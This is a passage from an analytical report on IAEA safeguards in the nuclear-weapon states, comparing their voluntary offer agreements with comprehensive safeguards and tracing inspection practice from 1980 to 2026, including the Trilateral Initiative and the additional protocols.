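The British and American texts are wider because they cover every nuclear facility except those the government excludes for national security reasons. The French and Soviet texts cover only the facilities the government designates. China offered only "some" of its installations, so its undertaking was closer to the Soviet one.

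If the British government left an ordinary commercial power station off its list, it would have to claim that national security required this, whereas the French government would not have to give a reason. In principle the IAEA could take a doubtful British or American omission to arbitration, because the tribunal may hear almost any dispute about how to interpret or apply the agreement. But it is hard to imagine a tribunal overruling a government about its own security. In every case, the agency can select facilities to inspect only from the list the state has given it.

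The American agreement gives the government more freedom to remove facilities than the British one, which allows removal only for national security reasons. According to the State Department's history, the United States may remove a facility if it becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance. Article 1 of the agreement itself lets the United States add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". Removing an ordinary power station would be hard to reconcile with the American promise to open all facilities except the sensitive ones, but the government would not have to give a reason.

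The states rank differently on reporting. France may offer as little as it likes, but the agency receives design information and accounting reports for everything on the French list, whether or not it sends inspectors. It receives much less from the United States, which reports nothing on an unselected facility unless the agency names that facility under the protocol. This is probably because Euratom was already collecting these records from French and British civil plants, so passing them to the agency took little extra work. The United States would have had to collect them specifically for the agency.

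The difference between a right and an obligation to inspect matters less than it seems, because none of the four agreements specifies how many facilities the agency must select. The British and French agreements give the agency an "obligation" to see that safeguards apply, but only at the facilities it has selected. The American and Soviet preambles add that the agency should spend no more than the purpose of the agreement requires. By contrast, a non-nuclear-weapon state's agreement obliges the agency to apply safeguards to all the state's peaceful nuclear material, so the agency has to find the money or explain to its members why it did not.

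One clause does limit withdrawals. Some safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states came from older agreements, such as contracts with suppliers. The four texts provide for suspending those safeguards, but each state must keep at least as much material of equivalent composition under safeguards as the older agreements would have covered.

The agency's means of enforcement resemble those in INFCIRC/153. If the agency cannot verify what it is supposed to verify, its board may call on the state to fix the problem and may then report the matter, including to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five states has a veto.

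France has accepted full inspection in its territories within the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, where the IAEA's *Agreement between the French Republic, the European Atomic Energy Community* covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. France had agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of those territories, so inspectors there can check whether it is keeping that commitment.

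### Britain after Euratom

Britain's departure from Euratom ended the 1976 agreement, because Euratom was one of its three parties. The replacement, between Britain and the IAEA alone, dates from 7 June 2018 and took effect at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, when the old agreement ended.

The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Safeguards Agreements with the IAEA* (2018) makes clear that the NPT did not require a replacement. But Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union requires it to run a safeguards regime as effective as Euratom's and with equivalent coverage. It is unusual for a nuclear-weapon state to have a treaty obligation to maintain safeguards at home.

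The main change in the new agreement is that Britain must maintain its own national accounting system and report directly to the agency, whose checks had been based on Euratom's accounts. The negotiators changed little else. The wording of the national security exclusion follows Mulley's 1967 statement, and the preamble still gives commercial reassurance as the reason for the offer.

The agency remains free to choose among British facilities. Article 76 ties this choice to "the nature of the offer made by the United Kingdom" and requires Britain to go on supplying information about facilities the agency has not chosen. Apart from what goes on the list of facilities and what may be removed from it, the agreement works much like a non-nuclear-weapon state's, with the same strategic points, inspection ceilings and rights to refuse individual inspectors.

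### One enrichment plant under both regimes

Suppose a company builds a centrifuge plant in the mid-1980s that produces 100 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year, enough to refuel four or five large reactors. Suppose first that the plant is in Japan, a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The Japanese government must send the agency the plant's design before any uranium arrives. It cannot exclude the plant from the agreement, because the agreement covers all of Japan's peaceful nuclear material. It may refuse to let the most sensitive drawings leave the country, but then inspectors must read them in Japan. It may also reject a particular inspector, and the agency would then propose another.

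Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts and the government reports them. The formula above limits routine inspection of the plant to nearly 180 person-days a year, since the yearly product counts as 160 effective kilograms and the roughly 700 tonnes of depleted uranium left over add about 35. The agency normally gives a week's notice but may make some visits without warning. Japan may confine inspectors to the strategic points, send its own officials with them and ask for a special balance area around the centrifuges.

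If the accounts show an unexplained loss, the agency may request a special inspection, which can include places beyond the strategic points. Japan can refuse to open a particular room while it consults the agency. The agency's board can then decide that access is essential and urgent and call on Japan to provide it without delay.

Now the Japanese government decides it wants ten tonnes of the product for weapons. That uranium contains 400 kg of uranium-235, or about five significant quantities. No procedure allows Japan to use it for weapons, because the exception for submarine fuel does not cover explosives. Building a second plant in secret would not get around the ban, because Japan's agreement covers undeclared material as well as declared. To end the agreement, Japan would have to leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that made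 leaving necessary.

If the same plant were in one of the nuclear-weapon states, the government would first decide whether to list it. France or the Soviet Union could leave it off without giving a reason. The United States and Britain could leave it off only if it had a link to national security, which they could probably find for an enrichment plant, since the same machines can produce uranium for warheads. In 1967, the American government planned to withhold its enrichment plants.

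If the government lists the plant, the agency may still choose not to inspect it. A British or French plant would still send design information and accounts to the agency. The Soviet government would send nothing, and an American plant would report only if the agency named it under the protocol.

If the agency selects the plant, its owner faces much the same inspections as the Japanese company would. The American and Soviet agreements require the agency to use the same procedures it applies to similar material in similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. The inspectors go to the same kinds of strategic points, and the government has the same right to reject individual inspectors. Once a plant is selected, the offer does what Canada and the others had asked for in 1967.

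An unexplained loss would again allow the agency to request a special inspection. But the American or Soviet government could take the plant off its list, and safeguards there would end when it specified. The government would have to tell the agency how much material the plant held, but inspectors would no longer have the right to check the figure. Britain could do the same if it cited national security.

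Withdrawing the ten tonnes for weapons would now require only a notice. The American government would tell the agency before the uranium left for a military plant, and safeguards on it would end when it was withdrawn. Britain would have to cite national security as its reason, and making warheads clearly qualifies. The inspectors would record the withdrawal, which both agreements permit.

Any of the nuclear-weapon states could secretly build a second plant for military work without breaking its safeguards agreement, because the plant would not be on the list of facilities open to inspection. A government that no longer wanted any inspection could consult the agency, then end the agreement on six months' notice and remain an NPT member in good standing.

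## What the agency chose to inspect, 1980 to 2009

On 9 December 1980, the day its agreement took effect, the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities open to inspection. Early in 1981 the agency picked two power reactors and one plant that made reactor fuel. For the next 25 years it usually inspected between one and four American sites at a time.

The American case is the clearest example of how selection worked, because the U.S. government has publicly described the steps. But the figures are incomplete, because the agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five nuclear-weapon states.

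### From the list to the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear facilities in the United States, proposes most of the entries on the list. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, it nominates a new facility once a company has applied for a licence to build it. Federal agencies then decide whether the facility has direct national security significance. If they find none, the State Department submits the updated list to Congress and, unless Congress objects, sends it to the IAEA. By 1998 the list held 214 NRC-licensed facilities and 36 belonging to the Department of Energy, which also runs the weapons complex. These figures come from *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a fact sheet by DTIRP, a Defense Department programme on treaty inspections.

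The agency consults the American government before selecting a plant, to make sure the choice would serve its purpose. After the selection, the government has 45 days to send the plant's design information, which the company and the NRC prepare together. An inventory of the nuclear material on site must follow within 30 days of the end of that month. The company leaves classified information out of the design questionnaire, and federal agencies decide case by case how to share any commercial secrets the agency needs.

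From this the agency proposes how it will inspect the plant, usually much as it inspects similar plants abroad. The two sides then negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets what inspectors may do at that site. Inspections can begin before the attachment takes effect. At the three facilities chosen in 1981, inspectors made "ad hoc" visits, which the agreement allows, until the first attachments took effect early in 1982.

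Before each visit the agency gives notice and names its inspectors. NRC staff go along, and the company provides escorts and records. According to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors usually examine the books, verify the inventory, test the operator's instruments, take samples and service their own equipment. The government can shield any process or component it considers sensitive, but the company must then make a reasonable effort to let the inspectors get their data some other way.

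The agency eventually stops inspecting the facility, which goes back to being eligible for selection. Until 1988, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the agency replaced the fuel plant and two power reactors it was inspecting about every two years. Fuel plants not under full inspection could still fall under the reporting protocol, and by the end of 1984 every American plant that made commercial power-reactor fuel was under either full inspection or the protocol.

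Rotating inspections among plants would be useless as a check on diversion, because a government could wait for the inspectors to move on. It makes sense as a way to share a commercial burden among American firms. But that burden was light, since an American fuel maker could expect about two years of full inspection, while a West German competitor had inspectors for as long as its plant ran.

### The centrifuge plant at Portsmouth

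The agency's most useful choice of the 1980s was probably the Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio, a government plant that never went into commercial service. In 1967 the United States had planned to withhold its enrichment plants, but it put Portsmouth on the list in July 1983, and the agency selected it the next month.

Centrifuge plants were new to inspectors and hard to inspect. Owners want to keep outsiders away from the machines, whose design is secret for commercial and military reasons, but inspectors must enter the machine halls to see whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make weapon-grade uranium. At Portsmouth the agency used a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times.

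Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands were running or building centrifuge plants, so what inspectors learned at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio would help them in countries where inspection was compulsory. Portsmouth also met both criteria that Australia had proposed in 1970–71, since its design was advanced and enrichment was a competitive international business. Inspections there ended in July 1985, after the Department of Energy cancelled the project and removed the nuclear material. The US government then took the plant off the list of facilities open to inspection.

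### Thirteen out of 250

The NRC counts more than 250 of its licensed facilities as eligible and 13 as selected and inspected at various times between 1980 and 2005. The 13 were:

| Type of facility | Number selected |
|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors | 6 |
| Plants making low-enriched uranium fuel | 5 |
| Projects diluting highly enriched uranium | 2 |

Elsewhere the NRC gives the number as 12, or about 20 with the Department of Energy's sites included. Either way, the agency inspected about one in twenty of the eligible commercial facilities over 25 years. The share at any one time was smaller. McGoldrick, then a State Department official, wrote in *US fissile material initiatives* (1995) that the agency had typically selected one to three of some 230 eligible facilities.

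The agency chose sensibly which types of facility to inspect. The United States had about a hundred power reactors, but after inspecting a few, inspectors had little to learn from another of the same design. Nuclear material is harder to account for in fuel plants, and their owners compete for foreign orders. The agency therefore gave fuel plants attention far out of proportion to their number.

Money was the most obvious reason the agency chose so few facilities. As more countries joined the NPT, the agency had more plants that it was legally bound to inspect, while its members often held its budget to zero growth. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research and advocacy group, reports in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) that when funds ran short, the agency usually cut inspections under the voluntary offers first. From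 1990 to 1993 it selected no American facilities, which the Defense Department fact sheet attributes to the budget.

The agency cut inspections in the five nuclear powers because its agreements with them set no minimum. The cuts also made sense for security. If 8 kg of plutonium disappeared in Japan, the government might be making its first bomb. If the same amount disappeared from an American civil store, theft would be a serious worry, but the United States already has nuclear weapons.

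The agency's plans reflect this difference. In the five nuclear-weapon states, its analysts study only how somebody could remove material from the selected facilities, whereas under comprehensive agreements they look for every route to a bomb. For a centrifuge plant, the IAEA (2014) gives four examples: removing the uranium gas that feeds it, the enriched product, the depleted remainder, or gas from the enrichment process itself.

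With so little money to spend, the agency needed each inspection to do more than provide reassurance about the plant. According to the NRC, the agency usually selects a plant because it is involved in international trade, because inspecting it may help the agency inspect better in other countries, or because the American government has asked for inspection to promote a non-proliferation aim of its own. The third reason became the main one in the 1990s, when the United States also began to pay for inspections.

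The United States began reimbursing the agency in 1994, when inspections resumed after the gap. Until then the agency had paid for them from its own budget. McGoldrick acknowledged that some people thought safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states were not worth the cost, but answered that they served every state's security, so governments had to find the money.

Reimbursement removed one obstacle but left the agency less free in practice to choose what to inspect. An inspectorate that can afford to work in a country only when the host pays is likely to go where the host wants it. In this case the host wanted inspectors at stores of surplus weapons material.

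### Surplus from the weapons programme

On 27 September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would open to IAEA inspection the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it no longer needed for defence. The 1967 offer had deliberately excluded the weapons programme, but the government was now offering material from inside it as evidence that the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War were real.

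The Nuclear Weapons Council, a body drawn from several government departments, had to decide how much material the military still needed. Some of the surplus was in buildings still used for national security work, so staff had to separate it before foreigners could enter. In September 1994 the United States listed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and inspectors first visited that month. The first inspection of surplus plutonium followed in December at Hanford in Washington state, according to the conference paper *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*. Plutonium at Rocky Flats, near Denver, came under inspection later.

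The United States told the agency that it would not take the Oak Ridge uranium back to make explosives. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's side of later talks on weapons material, was not much impressed by offers of this kind. In *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008), he put the material submitted at 10 tonnes of uranium and two tonnes of plutonium, and pointed out that the United States could have withdrawn it at will. The plutonium alone came to 250 significant quantities. The safeguards agreement did allow withdrawal, but Washington had made a political promise that went further than the agreement.

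Most of the surplus did not reach this stage in the 1990s. *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards*, a 1997 conference paper, divided it as follows.

| Surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium in 1997 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Under IAEA safeguards at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Rocky Flats | about 12 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium that the government expected to offer within several years | 27.6 tonnes |
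| Material that the Department of Energy was still assessing | about 85 tonnes |
| Material in classified forms | more than 100 tonnes |

Inspectors therefore had access to only about a twentieth of it. The main difficulty was the material in the last row. Much of it was still in the shape of weapon parts, and in 1995 the United States had no plant to convert them into a less revealing form.

The government had an easier solution for uranium. Operators can down-blend highly enriched uranium by mixing it with uranium of much lower enrichment until it is fit only for power reactors. At the two dilution projects in the NRC's count, operators did this while inspectors watched. These inspections may have achieved more than any others in the United States, because a government can take plutonium out of a store on a few days' notice but would need an enrichment plant to reverse down-blending.

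By the mid-2000s the agency was inspecting four American sites every month: Oak Ridge, Hanford, the Savannah River site in South Carolina and a plant at Lynchburg, Virginia. The first three held surplus American material. Lynchburg held highly enriched uranium that the United States had brought out of Kazakhstan in 1994, in Project Sapphire, to keep it away from thieves and would-be buyers. None of the four was inspected to reassure a foreign competitor. The visits came to about 48 a year, when the agency was making more than 2,000 inspections worldwide.

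### How to inspect a secret object

In January 1994 Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to consider putting some of the material from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection. They also agreed to consider opening all their nuclear material to the agency except what had direct national security significance. Russia's existing offer covered only what Moscow designated, so the second step would have brought it close to the American offer.

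The talks that followed became known as the Trilateral Initiative. Russian atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, American energy secretary Hazel O'Leary and IAEA director general Hans Blix launched it on 17 September 1996, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute. A joint working group met about five times a year. The three parties held 98 events in six years, including visits and workshops, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference summary.

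The group wanted a system in which each country would decide what to submit but could not withdraw it afterwards. Shea (2001) explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* why the voluntary offer agreements were unsuitable. They let a state take material back, and they made inspection depend on money that the agency did not have. They also relied on a state declaring exactly what it was submitting and letting inspectors measure and sample it freely, which neither country could lawfully do with weapon parts. And they set the threshold for raising an alarm at one bomb's worth of material, which meant little in countries with thousands of warheads.

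The agency could have dealt with all this by adding protocols to the existing agreements. Its staff preferred a new model agreement, partly because special protocols might look like another favour to the nuclear powers.

The group used an alarm level of about 1% of the material under inspection, reasoning that a loss of that size might begin to matter strategically, but it never formally adopted the figure. In a store with 34 tonnes of plutonium, the amount that the United States and Russia each agreed in 2000 to dispose of, 1% would be 340 kg, enough for more than 40 bombs by the agency's usual measure of 8 kg each. Inspectors would have planned their sampling in Russia around a loss of that size, whereas in Germany they would investigate a loss of 8 kg.

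The group also had to decide what to verify. It chose to have inspectors check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, without trying to prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. In principle a state could have submitted plutonium that had never been in a bomb, but this flaw was limited because the plutonium would still have been out of the state's reach. The group's choice was a middle course. Accepting only material with no secrets left in it would have required no new system. Both governments would have found it hard to let inspectors follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles, or confirm that an object was a particular part of a particular model.

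An ordinary inspection measures the amount and exact composition of the plutonium in a container. For a bomb's plutonium core, those figures are secrets that could help somebody design a weapon, and revealing them would break both national law and Article I of the NPT. The group concluded that every method the agency used would reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. It looked for an instrument that could not detect classified information and found none.

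Its solution was to measure everything and show the inspectors almost nothing. The name for the method is "attribute verification with information barriers". Instruments sit inside a closed system that compares the results with unclassified reference values and passes on only yes or no. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, gives the three questions that it answered:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
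2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more than a minimum mass, set separately for each facility?

The group used two instruments. One recorded gamma rays. Each isotope of plutonium emits them at characteristic energies, so the readings can be used to identify plutonium and calculate the ratio of its isotopes. The group counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The other instrument counted neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms often split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present.

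Suppose a container holds 4 kg of plutonium, of which 6% is plutonium-240. The neutron counter measures about 0.24 kg of plutonium-240, the gamma detector measures the 6%, and the computer divides 0.24 kg by 6% to get 4 kg. If the minimum for that facility is 2 kg, the inspectors see three green lights. A container with 3 kg would also show three green lights, so the inspectors cannot tell the two apart. Plutonium with 24% plutonium-240, which is typical of power reactors, would have turned the second light red.

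American and Russian scientists built a prototype called the AVNG, a large box that the operator put the container into and that shut itself down if anybody opened it. The agency was also to have reference samples of plutonium, some that should pass the tests and some that should fail, so inspectors could check that the lights were responding to what was in the box.

Both sides still had to trust the box. The host country needed to be sure that it leaked no secrets, and the inspectors that nobody had rigged it to show green. Steps that reassured one side tended to worry the other. If the agency supplied the equipment, the host would want to examine it using undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If the host built it, the inspectors would be relying on a machine made by the government they were checking. The group decided that all three parties should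 design, build and test the equipment together. Shea still called authentication, which meant confirming that the equipment had not been rigged, the agency's most challenging task.

After the measurement, the containers would go to a plant that turned the weapon parts into ordinary plutonium with no secrets in it. Inspectors would watch everything that went in and measure everything that came out using the agency's normal methods. Once a year they would go inside to check that no parts had piled up.

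### Why the system never came into use

By late 2001 the model agreement was in its ninth draft, and Russia and the United States were close to accepting it. They had picked the first sites, including a store for weapons material at Mayak in the Urals. A week after the 11 September attacks, the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, told his Russian and IAEA counterparts that the initiative might now be more important than ever. A year later the three parties declared its work complete and ended it.

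Shea, who had led the agency's office for the initiative throughout, blamed the change of governments. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that NPT members had agreed in 2000, which called for the initiative's completion, and President Putin's government was less keen on the initiative than Yeltsin's had been. The two countries had also agreed separately in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each. A different American team negotiated that agreement and told the agency only when the talks were nearly over, and Shea thought it drew attention away from the initiative.

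Mayhew also thinks political will ran out, but he lists more unresolved problems. The parties had not agreed how to authenticate the equipment or what made a submission irreversible. For example, they had not settled whether a state could swap one batch of plutonium for another, or when diluted material could leave inspection. The method worked only for plutonium because the group had not had time to develop one for highly enriched uranium. No one had settled who would pay, although the agency's director general had outlined five ways to raise the money.

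The working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would stop the agency from doing the job. Its conclusion deserves some caution, because the group was judging its own work and inspectors had not yet authenticated a complete system. But later events mostly support the conclusion. American and Russian laboratories continued without the agency, showed in 2009 that the prototype worked, and ran further tests in 2010 that satisfied Russian security officials. The agency would still have had to authenticate the system for itself.

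Cost does not seem to be the obstacle either. One unofficial estimate put inspection at $10 million a year. In 2001 the expected cost of disposing of the plutonium was $6.6 billion in the United States and about $2 billion in Russia.

The better explanation is that neither government was obliged to conclude an agreement. The NPT did not require them to let anyone verify their disarmament, and taking part in the initiative committed them to nothing, so they could stop when interest faded. Shea and Rockwood later argued that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones. Meanwhile, the United States had placed K-Area, a plutonium store at Savannah River, under its voluntary offer and said it would change the terms once the new system took effect. The system never took effect, so the plutonium there stayed under the old terms.

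### The additional protocols

While these talks went on, the agency was changing what it did in other countries. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Before then the agency had concentrated on the material that states declared. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history, specialists had recognised that a state might build a separate secret programme, but they believed that inspectors could not detect one and that governments would never let inspectors roam their territory looking for it. They assumed that other countries' intelligence services would raise the alarm.

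The additional protocol of 1997 was the main remedy. A state that signs it tells the agency about parts of its nuclear industry that ordinary accounts leave out, such as uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. It also accepts short-notice visits, called "complementary access", to places the agency does not routinely inspect.

The protocol could not expose a secret weapons programme in the five nuclear-weapon states, since they may lawfully have one. The American government accepted a protocol mainly to persuade other states to do the same. In May 1997 Clinton told the agency's board that the United States would accept the new measures as fully as its treaty obligations allowed. According to an NRC staff paper (1997), officials thought they needed this commitment to win over key non-nuclear-weapon states. Johnson had reasoned in much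 the same way thirty years earlier.

All five nuclear-weapon states concluded protocols. Those of the United States, Britain and France allow complementary access. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* says that China's and Russia's do not, and likens them to India's protocol, which covers supplying information and protecting secrets. In 2000 Britain passed a law that gave the agency's inspectors rights of access and made it a crime to supply false information.

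The American protocol goes furthest on paper. The United States signed it on 12 June 1998, the day after the agency's board approved it, according to the State Department's article-by-article analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. It took effect only in 2009, after Congress had passed a law to carry it out. American firms must report on uranium mining and milling, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, imports and exports, and research. They must also describe the buildings at any facility the agency has selected, according to the government notice in Visual Compliance's *Proposed Information Collection Comment Request Additional Protocol Report Forms*. A non-nuclear-weapon state must do this for all its nuclear sites, but the agency selects so few in the United States that the requirement does not apply to most American plants.

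The national security exclusion narrows the protocol further. The implementing law, now part of the U.S. Code, calls the protocol "completely voluntary" for the United States and applies the exclusion to "locations and activities with direct national security significance" and to any location or information associated with them. The government can therefore keep inspectors out of an ordinary commercial building if a visit would expose something sensitive next door.

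Managed access is the milder alternative, in which the government lets inspectors in but controls what they see. If a factory made centrifuge parts for a commercial enrichment company in one hall and warhead components in another, the government would leave the warhead hall out of its declaration and could refuse any request to visit it. If the agency asked to see the commercial hall, officials could take the inspectors in by a particular route, cover some machines and switch off computer screens. They could also refuse if they decided that even this would reveal too much.

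Non-nuclear-weapon states may also use managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone make a bomb. But inspectors must still be able to satisfy themselves that the site contains no undeclared nuclear activity, and the model protocol gives these states no general exclusion for national security. If the factory were in Japan, the inspectors would be there to find places like the second hall.

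Protocols in the nuclear-weapon states were still useful to the agency, mainly as a source of information about other countries. If an American company reports that it has exported centrifuge parts, the agency can check whether the buyer's government has reported receiving them. In its 2014 document, the IAEA hopes that information from the five will strengthen its conclusions about states with comprehensive agreements. The NRC has submitted several hundred entries for American declarations since 2009, and the United States was the first of the five to receive a complementary access visit.

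## What is inspected in the five states now, 2010 to 2026

In the mid-2000s the IAEA was visiting four American sites every month. By 2022 it was inspecting only one, the plutonium store at Savannah River, and nine facilities in the other four nuclear-weapon states. The annex to its annual report for 2023 shows the same number and types of facility.

| State | Facility | What it does |
|---|---|---|
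| China | HTR-PM, Shandong province | Generates power in a reactor of a new "pebble-bed" design |
| China | Shaanxi plant | Enriches uranium |
| France | Georges Besse II, Bollène | Enriches uranium |
| France | La Hague | Reprocesses spent fuel |
| France | Melox, Marcoule | Makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium |
| Russia | International Uranium Enrichment Centre store, Angarsk | Stores low-enriched uranium |
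| United Kingdom | Urenco, Capenhurst | Enriches uranium |
| United Kingdom | Thorp Product Store, Sellafield | Stores separated plutonium |
| United Kingdom | SNM Store 9, Sellafield | Stores separated plutonium |
| United States | K-Area, Savannah River | Stores plutonium |

The agency had 724 facilities under safeguards worldwide in 2023, so these ten were about 1.4% of the total. Ten is a loose count because the Capenhurst entry covers three enrichment buildings and the La Hague entry covers two reprocessing plants. The annex includes any facility that contains some safeguarded material, so inspectors do not necessarily check everything at a listed site.

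Half of the ten facilities handle separated plutonium, and three enrich uranium. Only one is a power reactor, while power reactors make up more than a third of the facilities in states with comprehensive agreements. The agency still seems to follow roughly the criteria that Australia proposed in 1970–71.

Urenco enriches uranium in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, and all three plants are under safeguards. The Dutch and German plants therefore bear no commercial burden that the British one escapes, which is what the offers of 1967 were meant to achieve. But the ten do not include Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico or any Russian enrichment plant.

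The Chinese reactor is probably on the list because inspectors can practise there on a pebble-bed reactor. This type of reactor burns a very large number of small balls of fuel that move through the core, so counting them individually, as inspectors can with fuel assemblies, is impractical. The agency is preparing methods for pebble-bed reactors, according to the IAEA director general's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

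Russia's only entry is a store for low-enriched uranium, so the agency inspects no weapon-usable material there.

### What the agency concludes about the five

The agency publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. The statement for 2024 groups states by how much the agency could check. The number in the second row below is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the number of states in the other groups from the 175 for which the agency drew a conclusion.

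| Group | States | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Other states with comprehensive agreements | About 90 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
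| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

The figure of 75 comes from DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. Another fifteen states got no conclusion because they still use an outdated agreement for countries with very little nuclear material. The results for 2025 were similar. In a June 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union told the agency's board that 75 states had the broadest conclusion for 2025 and that the agency was still evaluating another 63.

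To reach the broadest conclusion, the agency has to find no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material anywhere in the country. The evaluation takes years and covers trade records, satellite images and research papers as well as plant accounts.

The agency's conclusion for the five states covers only "nuclear material in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied", in the wording that Nuclear Engineering International quotes. For the United States, that means safeguarded plutonium in one store in South Carolina. The agency draws no conclusion about American power reactors, fuel plants or enrichment plants, or about the rest of the plutonium.

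The agency's conclusion also allows for withdrawals. If Britain withdrew a tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities, from a Sellafield store to make warheads, the agency could still truthfully report that the material had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreement allows. If Japan did the same, the agency could not draw even the narrower conclusion that declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

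States do sometimes withdraw material from safeguards. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the agency reported no withdrawals in France, Russia or Britain for 2022. The agency did not say the same of China or the United States, so presumably material left safeguards in one or both. The reason may have been innocent, such as an enrichment plant shipping its product to a fuel plant that the agency had not selected. But the agency's statement gives no amounts or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

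### How much plutonium the inspectors cover

The agency inspects few facilities in the five states, but those facilities hold most of the separated plutonium under its safeguards. At the end of 2023, they held 10,892 of the 12,118 significant quantities under safeguards worldwide, or 90%. At 8 kg each, that is about 87 tonnes. The non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive agreements together had less than 10 tonnes under safeguards.

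The share of the five states' plutonium that this covers depends on how much they have. Nine governments, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed in the 1990s to report their civilian plutonium to the agency each year. The figures below come from *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. They are for the end of 2024 unless marked otherwise. HEU stands for highly enriched uranium.

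| State | Separated civilian plutonium (tonnes) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 17,600 |
| France | 113.7 | 14,200 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 8,300 |
| United States | 49.4 | 6,200 |
| China (end of 2016) | 0.04 | 5 |
| **The five together** | **370.1** | **46,300** |
| Japan | 8.6 | 1,100 |

The world total was about 379 tonnes, so the five held about 98% of it, including some owned by other countries. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, most of it in Britain and France, where plants separated it from Japanese spent fuel. The agency would have to inspect that plutonium if it were in Japan, but it can choose whether to inspect it in Britain and France.

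Dividing 10,892 by 46,300 gives just under 24%. The agency therefore covers roughly a quarter of the separated civilian plutonium in the five states.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Every 8 kg of plutonium counts as one significant quantity, whether it came from a power reactor or a warhead. The agency counts it in nearly the same way.
- The agency's figure is for the end of 2023 and most of the stock figures are for a year later. Using the 2023 stocks hardly changes the answer.
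- The plutonium Russia reports owning is all in Russia, and China still has only what it last reported. China's real stock may well be larger, which would lower the share.
- Plutonium still inside spent fuel does not count. The agency had another 23,500 significant quantities of this kind under safeguards in the five, probably mostly in the storage pools at La Hague.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives a higher figure. It counts 146 tonnes of the world's civilian plutonium as under international safeguards, but it includes Euratom inspections, which cover all civilian plutonium in France. The panel's total matches the sum of the plutonium in France and Japan and the foreign-owned plutonium in Britain. Without the plutonium in Japan, about 37% of the five states' civilian plutonium would be under some kind of international inspection.

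The true share may be higher, since the stores the agency selected at Sellafield probably also hold British-owned plutonium. But how much weight to give Euratom is a matter of judgement, since France is a member.

Including military material lowers the inspected share sharply, to about 11%. This estimate is rough because the five governments do not report their full military stocks to the agency. The estimate assumes that they hold another 150 tonnes of plutonium and 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, both deliberately low round figures, and that the uranium is 90% uranium-235. The plutonium adds about 18,800 significant quantities and the uranium 36,000, which brings the total to about 101,000.

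That figure depends little on the guess about uranium, since the share would be 13% with 500 tonnes and 9% with 1,500 tonnes. About a tenth is a reasonable estimate, but all of the safeguarded tenth is plutonium. At the end of 2023 the agency had no highly enriched uranium under safeguards in the five states, although it was inspecting some at Oak Ridge and Lynchburg in the mid-2000s. France reports 5.4 tonnes of civilian highly enriched uranium and Britain about 0.6 tonnes.

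By comparison, states with comprehensive agreements had 1,377 significant quantities of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards, a little over 1% of the estimated stock in the five states.

### Inspection effort in Japan, Germany and Iran

No inspection numbers are published for the five states, so any comparison of effort has to rely on indirect evidence. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities" at more than 1,300 facilities and smaller locations, according to a speech reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025). That is an average of a little over two per site.

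If the ten facilities each received the average number of activities, they would account for about 23, or less than 1% of the total. If inspectors visited each one monthly, as they did the four American sites in the mid-2000s, there would be 120, or 4%. La Hague could push the total higher, because a large reprocessing plant needs far more inspection than a storage site. The share is probably a few per cent, but the agency could settle the question by publishing the number.

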